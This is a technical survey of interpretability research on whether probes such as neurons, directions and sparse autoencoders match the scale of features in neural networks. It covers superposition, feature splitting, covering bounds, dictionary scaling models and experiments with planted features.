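# Matching the Resolution of Interpretability Probes to the Scale of Features in Neural Networks

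## What it means for a probe to match the scale of a feature

Interpretability is the study of how a trained neural network gets from its input to its output. Researchers study the network's internal activity, which is the numbers that each layer computes and passes to the next. There are too many of these numbers to examine one at a time, so researchers divide the activity into units. A unit can be a single number, a weighted sum of numbers, or a whole layer. A probe is any procedure that reads a network's internal activity through units of a chosen size. Many authors use the word only for a classifier that they train on labelled examples, which is called a classifier probe here. The resolution of a probe is the size and number of the units it reads.

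Features, like probes, have a size. A network may encode one property of its input in a single number and spread another over hundreds of numbers, multiple layers or a sequence of words. Researchers usually choose a probe's size before they know the size of the feature, so they need to know whether the two have to match.

### Neurons, directions and subspaces

A language model cuts its text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For each token, every layer outputs a list of numbers called the activation vector, and each coordinate of that vector is a neuron. In a transformer, the architecture behind most current language models, a layer has two main parts: attention heads, which move information between tokens, and a multi-layer perceptron (MLP), which processes each token on its own. Both parts produce vectors, but inside an MLP an activation function acts on each coordinate separately,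 which gives features a reason to line up with single neurons. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) typically reserves the word "neuron" for coordinates of this kind. A word embedding, the vector with which a model first represents a word, gives features no such reason, because one could scramble its coordinates with an invertible matrix, undo the scrambling in the next layer's weights, and have the same model with different axes.

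Geometrically, a vector of n numbers is a point in n-dimensional space. A direction is an arrow of length one in that space, and the projection of an activation vector onto it is a weighted sum of the neurons' activations. A neuron is a direction along one axis. A subspace is the set of all weighted sums of a few chosen directions. For example, two directions span a plane.

A feature is a property of the input that the network represents internally, such as "this text is in French". Researchers have not agreed on a stricter definition, and their disagreement affects what it means for a probe to match a feature's scale. Olah (2022), in *Mechanistic Interpretability, Variables, and the Importance of Interpretable Bases*, objects to counting every function of the input as a feature, since "car and cat" would then have the same standing as "car". He prefers to define features as the independent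 units that a representation can be decomposed into. He compares the work to reverse-engineering a program from its memory, which requires finding out both how the memory divides into variables and what each variable represents. Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, call any subspace a feature and leave whether it means anything to be settled by experiment. Under that definition, any subspace a probe reads is a feature, so the probe cannot miss its feature. Asking whether a probe matches a feature's scale is therefore meaningful only if the network has units of its own, or at least if some ways of dividing its activity explain its behaviour better than others.

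Neural networks are hard to divide into features because they commonly use distributed representations, in which many neurons help represent each feature and each neuron helps represent many features. In the simplest case, two neurons represent two features, one along the direction (1/√2, 1/√2) and the other along (1/√2, −1/√2). Both neurons respond to both features, so neither neuron represents a single feature. But because the two directions are orthogonal, projecting the activations onto either one recovers its feature exactly.

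A neuron that responds to several unrelated features is polysemantic. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton et al., 2023) describes one in a small language model that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. The usual explanation is superposition, in which a layer stores more features than it has dimensions, so their directions cannot all be at right angles. Superposition makes neurons polysemantic, but *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li et al., 2026) points out that a rotation like the one above also does so, even without superposition.

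Bricken and colleagues found that neurons can also become polysemantic without superposition. Suppose a single on–off neuron helps to predict the next token, and there are four mutually exclusive, equally common features, each followed by a different token. If the neuron fires for only one feature, the model's average loss is (3/4) ln 3, or about 0.8. If it fires for two, the loss is ln 2, or about 0.7, so training favours the polysemantic neuron. A polysemantic neuron is therefore evidence that one neuron is the wrong size of probe for the features it responds to, but it doesn't show what the right size would be.

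### Three features in two neurons

Superposition limits what any probe can recover. Suppose three features, A, B and C, share a layer of two neurons. Their directions point to the corners of an equilateral triangle: A to (1, 0), B to (−1/2, √3/2) and C to (−1/2, −√3/2). When the features are active with values a, b and c, the activation vector is the sum of the three directions, each multiplied by its value. The neurons then read:

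- neuron 1 = a − b/2 − c/2
- neuron 2 = (√3/2)(b − c)

If only one feature is active at a time, with value 1, neuron 1 gives 1 for A and −1/2 for both B and C, so its reading doesn't distinguish B from C. Neuron 2 gives opposite signs for B and C, but it gives 0 for A, the same as when no feature is active. Projection onto B's direction gives 1 for B and −1/2 for both A and C. Applying a ReLU, the common activation function that replaces negative numbers with zero, then gives 1 for B and 0 for A and C.

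Feature B occupies one dimension and two neurons, so a probe that reads one neuron is too fine for it. A probe that reads the whole two-dimensional vector has the information about all three features but does not separate them.

Recovering the features gets harder as more of them are active together. With A and B both at 1, the vector is (1/2, √3/2), and its projections onto the directions of A, B and C are 1/2, 1/2 and −1. The ReLU sets the −1 to 0, which leaves A and B correctly identified but at half strength. With all three active, the directions sum to (0, 0), the same vector as when all three are absent, so no probe of any resolution can distinguish the two cases.

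In a milder form of the same failure, every activation vector has infinitely many explanations in terms of A, B and C, because adding an equal amount to a, b and c never changes the vector. If a, b and c are never negative and at least one feature is absent, the true explanation is the one with the smallest sum a + b + c.

This is why sparsity, or how rarely each feature occurs, matters so much. If each feature is active on half of all inputs, independently of the others, all three coincide on one input in eight. If each is active on one input in a hundred, all three coincide on one in a million, and at least two coincide on only about three in ten thousand. Elhage and colleagues trained a small network to store five features in two dimensions. It kept only the two most important when the features were dense, but began to store others on overlapping directions when they were sparse. *Sparse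 Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (2023) states that without high sparsity, interference between the features cancels any gain from superposition. A feature's scale therefore includes how often it occurs, as well as how many neurons, dimensions, layers and tokens it occupies.

### How a sparse autoencoder reads a layer

Nobody knows a trained network's feature directions in advance. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small network trained to find them without labels. Its encoder turns an activation vector x into a list of values, f = ReLU(E(x − s) + t), where E is a matrix and s and t are learned offsets. Its decoder rebuilds the vector as x̂ = s + f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + …, where each d is a direction of length one. These directions form a dictionary, and each entry, with its direction and activation value, is called a latent. Training minimises ‖x − x̂‖² + λ(f₁ + f₂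 + …), the reconstruction error plus a penalty on total activation, which drives most latents to zero on any one input. The weight λ sets how much the penalty counts relative to the error. The directions need a fixed length because training could otherwise lower the penalty without changing the reconstruction, by shrinking the values f and lengthening the vectors d.

Two numbers describe the resolution of an SAE. Dictionary width is the number of latents, and L0 is the average number of latents active on one input. Bricken and colleagues trained SAEs with widths from 512 to 131,072 on the same 512-neuron MLP layer, using 8 billion activation vectors.

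On the triangle, an SAE with three latents can settle on the three true directions, and the penalty then favours the explanation with the smallest total activation, which is the correct one. But if A and B are sometimes active together at value 1, a fourth latent along (1/2, √3/2) can reconstruct their sum with a total activation of 1, while separate latents for A and B need a total of 2. The fourth latent therefore lowers the loss even though the layer has only three features, so what the probe finds depends partly on the width of the dictionary.

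### Too fine and too coarse

An SAE is one of several instruments. *The Quest for the Right Mediator* (Mueller, Brinkmann and colleagues, 2024) surveys the units that researchers have used to explain network behaviour. The paper calls these units mediators because each is a candidate link in the causal chain from input to output. Researchers test a candidate with an intervention, setting the unit to another value and measuring how much the output changes.

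A network has few layers, so even slow methods can cover all of them, but each layer carries many features, and intervening on a layer often has side effects. Neurons are still easy to examine one by one, though many are polysemantic. Sets of neurons can capture a feature that several neurons share, but a layer of n neurons has 2ⁿ possible sets. Attention heads are few and capture relations between tokens, but they are also almost always polysemantic, and when a researcher removes one head, others may compensate.

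Directions and subspaces that are not aligned with the neuron axes fit distributed features better, but there are infinitely many of them, and finding the right ones takes labelled data, a hypothesis or an additional trained model such as an SAE. Mueller and colleagues also include non-linear units, which few causal studies have tried. Their survey presents a recurring trade-off in matching probes to features. Researchers can list every unit that the architecture supplies, but features may not align with them. Units that can fit any feature have to be found by optimisation, which introduces its own errors.

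"Resolution" therefore covers several settings, and a probe can be right in one and wrong in another.

| What varies | Too little | Too much |
|---|---|---|
| Number of neurons | The probe misses neurons that carry part of the feature | Other features enter the reading |
| Dimension of the unit | A single direction flattens a ring or a curve, so different values look alike | The subspace takes in neighbouring features |
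| Dictionary width | One latent covers several features | Several latents divide one feature, or stand for combinations |
| L0 | Few latents may fire together, so single latents must stand for combinations | Many different mixtures of latents rebuild the same vector |
| Layers | The probe sees one part of a feature that spans several layers | Distinct steps of the computation blur together |
| Tokens | The probe sees one word of a pattern that needs the whole phrase | Averaging over a passage dilutes a feature confined to one word |
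| Flexibility of a classifier probe | A linear classifier misses a feature that is present in non-linear form | The classifier computes the feature itself, from ingredients that the network may never combine |

Reading more neurons makes a probe coarser, whereas widening a dictionary generally makes it finer. Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues (2025) note in *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* that, at the extreme, an ever larger and sparser dictionary ends up with one latent per data point, which reconstructs all the data without explaining it.

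The same review treats the choice of layer as unsettled. Some evidence suggests that language models spread a representation over several layers. If so, a standard SAE, which reads one layer, would capture only part of it. Crosscoders, a relative of the SAE, can reconstruct the activations of many layers at once. Transcoders use the activations of one layer to predict those of the next.

Flexibility is the least obvious kind of resolution, because it concerns how a probe reads a unit rather than the unit's size. If a neuron stores two features with opposite signs, its activation is a − b. A linear readout of a picks up b just as strongly, so if the two are independent and vary equally, it can explain at most half of the variance of a. A readout with a ReLU can recover a from the positive part of the activation and b from the negative part with its sign flipped, and it fails only when both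 features are active. Shi and colleagues report that, for two features in one dimension, the share of variance the ReLU recovers approaches 1 as the features become sparser. The neuron is the same in both cases, so the linear readout's poor result reflects the limits of that readout and doesn't show that the neuron lacks the feature.

A probe may also be too powerful, recovering features that the model itself cannot read. Bricken and colleagues passed over more powerful dictionary-learning algorithms partly because of this worry. They expected an SAE's encoder, which resembles an MLP layer, to be about as powerful as one.

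### Four answers

Whether the resolution of a probe must match the scale of a feature has drawn at least four answers.

*Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* (Leask, Bussmann and colleagues, 2025) disputes the strong form of the view that a wide enough dictionary finds the true units, which holds that SAEs can find a unique and complete list of indivisible features. Bricken and colleagues come near the general view when they suppose that the network builds more complex directions from a "basic set" of meaningful ones, but they stay agnostic on whether models are fundamentally composed of features.

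**The probe must match the shape of each feature.** *Subspace-Aware Sparse Autoencoders for Effective Mechanistic Interpretability* (Dalili and Mahdavi, 2026) argues that some features occupy subspaces of several dimensions, and that a dictionary of single directions splits them. Its method replaces each direction with a learned subspace.

**The network's own neurons are fine-grained enough.** Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) report in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* that MLP neurons give as sparse a description as SAE latents, with no extra model to train.

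The right unit depends on the task. Leask and colleagues advise researchers who keep using SAEs to choose an SAE size that suits the task, and Mueller and colleagues say the choice of unit should depend on the goals of the study.

These claims are compatible. The claim about neurons concerns MLP neurons, and it could be true of them but false of vectors whose axes are arbitrary. A feature could also have a definite shape of its own and still be more detailed than some task requires.

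The dependence on the task has a longer history in neuroscience. *Multilevel Interpretability of Artificial Neural Networks* (He, Achterberg and colleagues, 2024) adopts the neuroscientist David Marr's three levels of analysis and illustrates them with a cash register. At the computational level, the register adds. At the algorithmic level, it may work on decimal digits and carry from the right. At the implementation level, it uses gears or silicon. A claim about a language model can likewise concern its ability to complete sentences grammatically, the steps by which it finds the subject and its number, or the neurons that encode the number. He and colleagues hold that no level suffices alone and that findings at one level constrain the others. A level of analysis differs from the size of a probe, since a claim about implementation may concern one neuron or a whole layer, but researchers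 who have not chosen a level have little basis for choosing a size.

*Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* (Hu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) argues that researchers should treat their choice of unit as a hypothesis and check it with evidence from adjacent levels. Researchers tend to start with a favoured unit, get promising results, and conclude that the network organises its computation at that level. Under the paper's proposal, someone who finds a selective neuron should ask whether the relevant computation survives in the rest of the population, and someone who finds structure across a population should ask whether a few neurons would be enough.

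Researchers have found evidence of features at the scale of both populations and single units. In the prefrontal cortex, neuroscientists could still decode task variables from a population after excluding the individually selective neurons. In image-generating networks, researchers found single units with clear meanings and changed the output by manipulating them.

The triangle shows what the upward check can catch. A researcher who tried only inputs with B or C would find that neuron 2 separates them perfectly, and might take it for the unit that carries the distinction. But setting neuron 2 to zero while B is active leaves neuron 1 at −1/2. Projecting the remaining activation onto either B's or C's direction gives 1/4, which is a quarter of the original reading for B. Part of B was therefore in neuron 1, which has the same value for B and C.

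## Theory: how probes of the wrong size distort what they find

In the triangle example, each feature lay along one direction, so an SAE with three latents had units of the right size. Other features need several dimensions. In the activations of some language models, the months of the year form a ring, which takes two dimensions. Each SAE latent has only one direction, so the SAE can either combine two or more latents for every month or use a separate latent for each stretch of the ring. The second option is a case of feature splitting, in which several narrow latents replace one unit.

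Splitting misleads because each narrow latent looks like a feature in its own right. A researcher who inspects latents one at a time might find a detector for early spring and another for late autumn, and neither would reveal the ring. Theory can show when a dictionary has to split a feature, when training will split it even when it doesn't have to, and what the other features in the layer lose as a result.

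### Covering a feature with too few directions

Dalili and Mahdavi calculate how many directions a dictionary needs to cover one feature. Suppose the feature fills a d-dimensional subspace and has a fixed magnitude t, so its activation vectors lie on a sphere of radius t (a circle when d = 2). For each input, the dictionary can build any weighted sum of at most k of its directions. It covers the feature to error ε if every activation vector lies within ε of such a sum.

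If k is smaller than d, the number of directions N must satisfy

N ≥ C (t/ε)^((d−k)/k)

where the constant C depends on d, k and the range of values that the feature takes, but not on the error. Once k reaches d, the requirement drops to d directions, since any d perpendicular directions in the subspace rebuild every vector exactly.

A circle has d = 2, so with one active direction the exponent is 1 and the bound grows in proportion to t/ε. The exact number follows from trigonometry. One direction can reconstruct only points on its own line, and a point at an angle θ from that line is t sin θ away from it. For an error of at most 10% of t, θ can be at most 5.74 degrees, so each direction covers an arc of 11.48 degrees. If its coefficient can be negative, it also covers the opposite arc, and the full circle needs 16 directions (360/22.96 = 15.7). If coefficients can't be negative, it needs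 32. If two basis directions can be active together, 2 are enough and the error is zero. Reducing the allowed error from 10% to 1% raises the counts for one active direction from 16 to 158 and from 32 to 315, but 2 directions are still enough when both can be active.

The theorem allows negative coefficients, but the latents of a ReLU SAE are never negative, so an SAE with one active latent needs 32 directions. With two active latents, it needs three directions rather than two. These can be 120 degrees apart, so that every point on the circle lies between two neighbouring directions.

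The proof of the bound compares areas, which are easiest to picture on an ordinary sphere in three dimensions. With k = 1, each direction covers two caps, around the points where its line passes through the sphere. At 10% error the two caps make up 0.5% of the surface, so covering the sphere takes at least 200 directions. With k = 2, each pair of directions spans a plane and covers a band around the sphere that makes up a tenth of the surface. Five directions form ten pairs, but their bands overlap and leave gaps, so covering the sphere takes at least six directions. With k = 3, three directions are enough.

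In general, the points near the span of k directions make up a share of the sphere at most proportional to (ε/t)^(d−k), and N directions form roughly N^k groups of size k. The regions near these groups' spans must together cover the part of the sphere that the feature uses. So N^k (ε/t)^(d−k) must be at least some constant, and taking the k-th root gives the bound. Directions that point partly out of the subspace don't help, because projecting them into it only brings them closer to the feature.

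The exponent depends heavily on k. For a ten-dimensional feature, it is 9 with one active direction, 1 with five and 1/9 with nine, so halving the error multiplies the bound by 512, 2 and 1.08 respectively. The bound therefore grows much faster for a probe that reads the feature one direction at a time than for a probe that is only one dimension too small.

### When the bound applies

The bound relies on an assumption that Dalili and Mahdavi call local richness. At magnitude t, the feature must take every value within some angle of a central direction in its subspace, and likewise around the opposite direction, so that it fills at least a patch of the sphere. The bound holds when the permitted error is small enough relative to that patch. If the days of the week were seven exact points with no variation around them, seven directions would cover them however small the permitted error, and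 the bound would not apply.

Many curves also fail the assumption, which Dalili and Mahdavi describe as mild. A curve that winds through three dimensions, such as a helix, has no area on a sphere. A number of directions proportional to t/ε, placed along the curve, is enough to cover it, whereas the formula for d = 3 and k = 1 gives (t/ε)². The formula overstates the splitting for such a feature because it depends on the number of dimensions the feature spans, not the number of ways it can vary.

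The size of k matters more in practice. Dalili and Mahdavi extend the bound to activation vectors that contain noise and other features. This replaces ε with ε + η + μst, where η limits the size of the noise, s is the number of active features, and μ is the largest cosine between directions in two features' subspaces. Here k counts all the latents active on an input, and it must still be smaller than the dimension of the one feature for the bound to apply. The SAEs in their main comparison on GPT-2, an early language model from OpenAI, had an L0 of 120. A ring needs only two of those 120 latents, so geometry forces such an SAE to split it only if other features use nearly all the rest.

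Splitting can also require more training data. Dalili and Mahdavi show that giving each of N directions at least one example takes on the order of N log N activation vectors. Estimating the feature's subspace takes a number that grows only as d²(t/ε)², up to a logarithmic factor. With one active direction, N grows as (t/ε)^(d−1), so splitting needs clearly more data from about four dimensions upward. For a ring, estimating the subspace has no advantage by this comparison.

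### Why an L1 penalty favours extra directions

Even if an SAE has enough active latents to use a basis, its training objective may favour adding more latents. The L1 penalty, which applies to total activation, favoured a fourth latent on the triangle, and it has a similar effect within a single feature. For a point on the circle at 45 degrees to both basis directions, two basis latents need values of t/√2 each, a total of √2 t, or about 1.41t. A single latent that points straight at it needs only t. Both reconstructions are exact, but the extra latent cuts the penalty by 29%.

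The general proof by Dalili and Mahdavi uses the fact that an L1 penalty pushes every active latent below the value that would reconstruct the input exactly. They write the loss as half the squared error plus λ times the total activation. Lowering a latent slightly below its exact value reduces the penalty and at first adds almost no error, and the best value is λ below the exact one. For an input at 45 degrees to two basis directions, this leaves an error of λ along each, so the combined error has length √2 λ and also points at 45 degrees. Adding a new latent in that direction, with a small value a, lowers the error term by about √2 λa but raises the penalty by only λa, so the loss falls.

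The same holds for every direction in the feature's subspace except the basis directions and their opposites, provided λ is below t/√d and the activation vectors are spread evenly over the sphere. Dalili and Mahdavi also consider a dictionary with a basis and some spare copies of its directions. Turning one copy by any angle, however small, towards the average of the basis directions lowers the loss, so this dictionary is not even a local minimum.

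More data would not remove this pressure. *Towards Principled Evaluations of Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability and Control* (2024) considers points drawn from two clouds on opposite sides of the origin. An SAE with two latents learned one latent per cloud, the solution a researcher would hope for. But the paper shows that with 1,000 latents, other solutions have a lower loss than this one, even with infinite data.

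Dalili and Mahdavi point out that the L1 result does not cover TopK SAEs. A TopK SAE keeps a fixed number of its strongest latents on each input and sets the rest to zero, so each active latent takes up one place regardless of its value. *C²R* (2026) argues that TopK still favours both splitting and absorption, in which a general latent fails to fire where a more specific latent has taken over its role. If one latent replaces two, the SAE can use the freed place to reconstruct something else.

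That argument compares solutions with equally good reconstructions. Absorption can meet this condition. *A is for Absorption* (2024) proves that when a specific feature always comes with a general one, absorption lowers the penalty while keeping the reconstruction perfect. A ring is harder to split without loss, because a single latent is exact only for the points along its own direction. The SAE therefore loses some accuracy for each place it frees by splitting the ring, and whether this trade is worthwhile depends on what else the layer contains.

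Splitting can be avoided in principle. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* (Bhalla, Fel and colleagues, 2026) gives conditions under which a small, fixed group of latents captures a whole feature manifold, meaning a feature whose values form a curve or surface. The dictionary must contain k directions that exactly span the manifold's subspace, the reconstruction error must be low, and every pair of directions in the dictionary must have a cosine below 1/(2k−1). For a ring, k is 2, so the cosine must be below 1/3 and the directions must be more than 70 degrees apart.

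The extra directions that an L1 penalty favors break this last condition. When sixteen directions cover a circle with one active at a time, neighboring directions are only 11 degrees apart, with a cosine of 0.98. The two theorems are therefore compatible. Bhalla and colleagues describe a dictionary that would capture the ring, while the L1 argument shows that the penalty creates pressure to move away from that dictionary during training.

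Making the unit as large as the feature removes that reason. In Dalili and Mahdavi's method, an input activates whole groups of latents, and the latents inside a group are not penalized separately. They prove that, for a single feature spread evenly over its sphere, minimizing the loss assigns practically every input to one group, which spans exactly the feature's subspace. The proof assumes that the group has at least d latents, that one group is active at a time, and that the penalty is small enough. It does not cover inputs that contain several features, where the encoder must also choose the right groups.

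### Dividing a fixed number of latents

A latent used for a split feature can't be used for another feature. *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds* (Michaud, Gorton and McGrath, 2025) estimates this loss with a model adapted from *Neural Scaling Laws Rooted in the Data Distribution* (Brill, 2024). Brill studied how a network of limited size should divide its capacity among subtasks when a few are common and most are rare. Michaud and colleagues replace capacity with latents and subtasks with features.

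Suppose feature i is active on a share p_i of inputs and the SAE gives it n_i latents. Let L_i(n_i) be the lowest average loss on that feature, reconstruction error and penalty together, when it is active. The model assumes that each latent serves only one feature, that its direction lies in that feature's subspace, and that the subspaces are all perpendicular. By Pythagoras's theorem the squared errors of different features then add up, and so do the penalties. The problem is to minimise

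p₁L₁(n₁) + p₂L₂(n₂) + p₃L₃(n₃) + …

with the total number of latents fixed at N.

Perpendicular subspaces are a strong assumption because they rule out superposition, the main reason for using an SAE. Michaud and colleagues acknowledge that real features are not perpendicular and that absorption also violates their assumptions, but they make the assumptions anyway to keep the model tractable.

The analysis starts with discrete features, which are either absent or present with value 1. Without a latent, such a feature adds a loss of 1 whenever it appears. One latent reconstructs it, leaving only the penalty λ, and more latents don't help. A latent for feature i therefore reduces the expected loss by p_i(1 − λ), where p_i is the feature's frequency. The best use of N latents is one for each of the N most frequent features, so widening the dictionary adds features in order of frequency. If the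 frequencies follow a power law, p_i ∝ i^−(1+α), the loss from the features without latents is proportional to N^−α.

A feature manifold can keep absorbing latents, because each new one describes a smaller stretch more cheaply. Michaud and colleagues represent this with a loss that falls gradually, L(n) = n^−β, and at first assume that all features have the same β. At the optimum, one more latent must lower the total loss by the same amount wherever it goes, since otherwise moving a latent would help. The saving from one more latent on feature i is βp_i n_i^−(1+β). Setting this equal across features gives

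n_i ∝ p_i^(1/(1+β)) ∝ i^−γ, where γ = (1+α)/(1+β).

Let D be the number of features that receive any latents. The last of them gets about one, so n_i is about (D/i)^γ, and adding up all the latents gives

N ≈ D^γ (1 + 2^−γ + 3^−γ + … + D^−γ).

If β is smaller than α, then γ is greater than 1 and the sum in brackets approaches a constant as D grows. N is then proportional to D^γ, and the number of features found grows only as

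D ∝ N^((1+β)/(1+α)).

If β is larger than α, the sum grows as D^(1−γ), so the number of features discovered, D, is proportional to the width, N. With α = 0.5 and β = 0.1, D grows as N^(1.1/1.5), or about N^0.73. Increasing the width tenfold then yields about 5.4 times as many features, and increasing it a thousandfold yields about 158 times as many.

The loss falls as N^−α when β is larger than α and as N^−β when β is smaller. Both are smooth power laws, so a researcher who widens a dictionary and sees the loss decline steadily cannot conclude from this alone that the new latents represent new features.

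A single manifold can cause the slowdown. Michaud and colleagues simulated a dictionary in which only the most frequent feature was a manifold and the rest were discrete, with α = 0.5. When β was far below α, 100 million latents found only 3 million features. Since a discrete feature uses one latent, about 97 million went to the manifold. The manifold took so many because adding latents to it kept reducing the loss. If β is 0.05, for example, its 97-millionth latent reduces the loss about as much as the first latent on a feature ranked around three-millionth by frequency. The simulation assumes that the manifold's power law continues without limit, so whether the result applies to real SAEs depends on how far the power law continues in them.

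### Toy circles and spheres

Michaud and colleagues trained ReLU SAEs with an L1 penalty to reconstruct points on a circle of radius 1. As they added latents, each one fired on a shorter arc, an arrangement called tiling. The loss fell slightly with each increase in width and levelled off after the circle had taken up dozens of latents.

The L1 argument explains both the decline and the levelling off. With M evenly spaced directions and an exact reconstruction, the lowest possible total activation, averaged over the circle, is tan(π/M)/(π/M). This is 1.27 for 4 latents, 1.05 for 8 and 1.006 for 24, and it never falls below 1. Most of the reduction comes from the first few latents added beyond the basis.

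Spheres of higher dimension can use far more latents, and for some the loss kept falling up to at least 10,000 latents. For spheres of six to eight dimensions, the loss between 100 and 10,000 latents fell with an exponent β of roughly 0.05. If common features in a language model had this shape and α were around 0.5, most latents in a very wide dictionary would tile those features.

The result changed when the same researchers varied the magnitude, drawing points at distances of 0.5 to 2 from the origin instead of always 1. The loss then levelled off at about 2d latents for a feature of d dimensions, and tiling stopped there. An SAE probably reaches this number by learning a basis with two latents per dimension, one for the positive direction and one for the negative. JumpReLU SAEs, in which a latent stays at zero until its input passes a learned threshold, behaved the same way. Michaud and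 colleagues regard varying magnitude as the more realistic case and call this finding probably the strongest argument against the danger their model describes.

The early plateau does not fit easily with the L1 argument. At 45 degrees, an extra direction cuts the penalty by 29% at any magnitude, so more latents should still have helped. The encoder is a likely reason, though neither group tested this. Dalili and Mahdavi assume the best possible latent values for every input, but a real encoder computes each latent from one weighted sum and a threshold. At radius 1, a latent with a threshold of 0.92 fires on points within about 23 degrees of its direction. At radius 2 it fires on points within about 63 degrees, and at radius 0.5 it never fires, so it cannot pick out a fixed arc when the magnitude varies. A basis latent with a threshold of zero avoids this problem because it fires on the same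 half of the plane at every radius.

If that explanation is right, the encoder limits splitting more than the feature's geometry does. SAEs with more powerful encoders might then tile features that a simple ReLU SAE leaves whole.

### What the theorems leave to measurement

Whether a trained SAE wastes its latents depends on how α compares with β, and researchers know neither value for a real network. Michaud and colleagues tried to estimate α using Gemma Scope, a public set of SAEs trained on Google's Gemma 2 models. They ranked latents by how often they fire and found that frequency scaled as rank to the power −0.74 in an SAE with about 16,000 latents and −0.57 in one with about 32,000. They suggested, based on these results, that α is about 0.5 to 0.7.

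By their own formula, however, the power should be −(1+α), so these slopes would make α negative, which the model does not allow. Taken at face value, such a slow decline would suggest the harmless regime. The slopes are weak evidence either way, because tiling turns one common feature into many latents that each fire rarely, which distorts the frequencies used for the estimate. Michaud and colleagues also give a "highly speculative" estimate of α, between 0.07 and 0.34, based on the rate at which language models improve with size.

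Latents that tile a low-dimensional manifold have almost parallel directions, so tiling should be visible in the dictionary. Michaud and colleagues measured the cosine between each latent's direction and that of its nearest neighbour. In SAEs on the twelfth layer of a Gemma 2 model with 2 billion parameters, few latents had an almost identical neighbour. Some of these SAEs had between 10 and 100 latents with a cosine above 0.97. In the one they examined closely, each such latent's neighbour never fired in over 250 million tokens, so the pairs were not tiling a manifold.

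In an SAE on Inception-v1, an image classifier, a meaningful fraction of latents did have nearly parallel neighbours, but these may just be duplicates, because an L1 penalty hardly discourages two latents from sharing a direction. A lack of close neighbours is informative only about low-dimensional manifolds. By a rough packing estimate, 10,000 directions in eight dimensions can all be at least about 30 degrees apart, so an SAE could tile an eight-dimensional feature heavily without producing any near-duplicates.

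The shape of real features is also uncertain. The covering bound and the L1 argument both assume that a feature has a known dimension and a fixed magnitude. A feature that varies in only one way may still bend, or "ripple", through many dimensions, and Michaud and colleagues say they do not know how an SAE would treat it. With so many dimensions, even a plateau at 2d latents would leave many latents on a single feature.

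Measurements on trained models suggest that splitting occurs, but less cleanly than in the toy circle. Bhalla and colleagues trained five kinds of SAE, including TopK, on Llama 3.1 8B, a language model from Meta. For features such as colours and years, they added latents one at a time and recorded how much of the feature the group explained. This amount levelled off only when the number of latents was well over the number of dimensions the feature spans. The latents overlapped instead of dividing the manifold into separate stretches. Bhalla and colleagues call this mixture of capture and tiling "dilution".

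## Experiments with planted features

In a trained language model, researchers have to infer a feature's dimension from the same activations they use to test the probe. They can avoid this problem by constructing their own activations. The experimenter chooses a set of directions or subspaces, decides how often and how strongly each feature occurs, and adds up the active features to produce each activation vector. The experimenter trains the probe on these vectors alone, then compares its latents with the planted features, usually by taking the cosine between each planted direction and the direction of the nearest latent. Only this kind of evidence lets researchers directly measure a mismatch between probe and feature.

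### Features that share a dimension

In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage and colleagues planted the features but let training determine their directions. They trained a network to compress a list of feature values into fewer dimensions and rebuild the list with a ReLU. They weighted the error on each feature by its assigned importance.

The smallest case has two features and one dimension. Suppose each feature is on, with value 1, with probability p, and an error on the second feature counts I times as much as an error on the first. The network can give the dimension to the first feature and always guess p for the second, which costs I·p(1 − p) on average. It can also store the two features in opposite directions, which fails only when both are on and cancel out, so the average cost is p²(1 + I). Sharing is cheaper when

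p < I/(1 + 2I).

If the two features are equally important, the network should store both in the same dimension when each is on less than a third of the time. If the second feature is only a tenth as important, the limit drops to a twelfth of the time. So at p = 0.1, the network should store both features if they are equally important, but drop the second if it is a tenth as important.

In trained networks, Elhage and colleagues found that a feature got its own dimension, shared one or was left out, depending on its sparsity and importance, with sharp boundaries between these outcomes. They also calculated what fraction of a dimension each feature had by dividing the squared length of its vector by the sum of all the features' squared projections onto its direction. Two opposite features have 1/(1 + 1), or half a dimension each. The three features of the triangle have 1/(1 + 1/4 + 1/4), or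 two-thirds each. A feature's scale can therefore be less than one dimension.

### Features that need several dimensions

Later experiments fixed the directions in advance and then tested the probe. Dalili and Mahdavi planted 256 features in a 768-dimensional space, each in a subspace of 1 to 16 dimensions. Each activation vector contained four active features and a little noise. They trained TopK SAEs and their own grouped dictionaries on about 12 million vectors. Every dictionary had 4,096 directions, and the grouped ones activated four groups at a time.

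For the TopK SAEs, the table gives the number of latents that supplied 90% of the activity within a feature's subspace. For the grouped dictionaries, it gives the number of groups needed to span 90% of the subspace. Brackets show the share of the feature's variance that the dictionary reconstructed.

| Feature dimension | TopK, L0 of 64 | TopK, L0 of 32 | Groups of 16, L0 of 64 | Groups of 8, L0 of 32 |
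|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.0 (99.5%) | 2.0 (99.6%) | 1.0 (97.8%) | 1.0 (91.6%) |
| 4 | 8.1 (98.1%) | 8.0 (98.5%) | 1.0 (98.9%) | 1.0 (96.0%) |
| 8 | 17.9 (96.6%) | 15.0 (96.7%) | 1.0 (98.4%) | 1.0 (97.6%) |
| 12 | 25.9 (94.6%) | 22.7 (94.3%) | 1.0 (97.8%) | 2.0 (84.1%) |
| 16 | 31.8 (92.6%) | 646.8 (47.1%) | 1.2 (95.6%) | 2.1 (83.0%) |

In nine of the ten TopK results, the SAE used about two latents per dimension, the same number at which latent use levelled off for Michaud and colleagues' toy spheres of varying magnitude. The SAE divided these features among latents, but far less finely than a dictionary that covers a feature one direction at a time.

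The exception is the 16-dimensional feature at an L0 of 32. Thirty-two active latents are more than enough for one such feature, so the covering bound doesn't force a split, but the four active features have to share those latents. If the planted dimensions were spread evenly from 1 to 16, four features would need 34 active latents on average, slightly more than the SAE had. At an L0 of 64, even four 16-dimensional features would fit. All the features had the same expected strength, so those with the most dimensions used the most latents for the same amount of variance, and the SAE lost accuracy on them first.

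Unless very few of the 256 features had 16 dimensions, the same latents must have counted towards several of them, because seven features with 647 separate latents each would need more than the whole dictionary. The count is therefore not evidence that 647 latents tiled one feature. The SAE reconstructed less than half of the variance, so it had largely lost the feature. The experiment also gave the SAEs little opportunity to split features more finely. On the same assumption about the dimensions, two latents per dimension would take 4,352 latents, more than the 4,096 in the dictionary.

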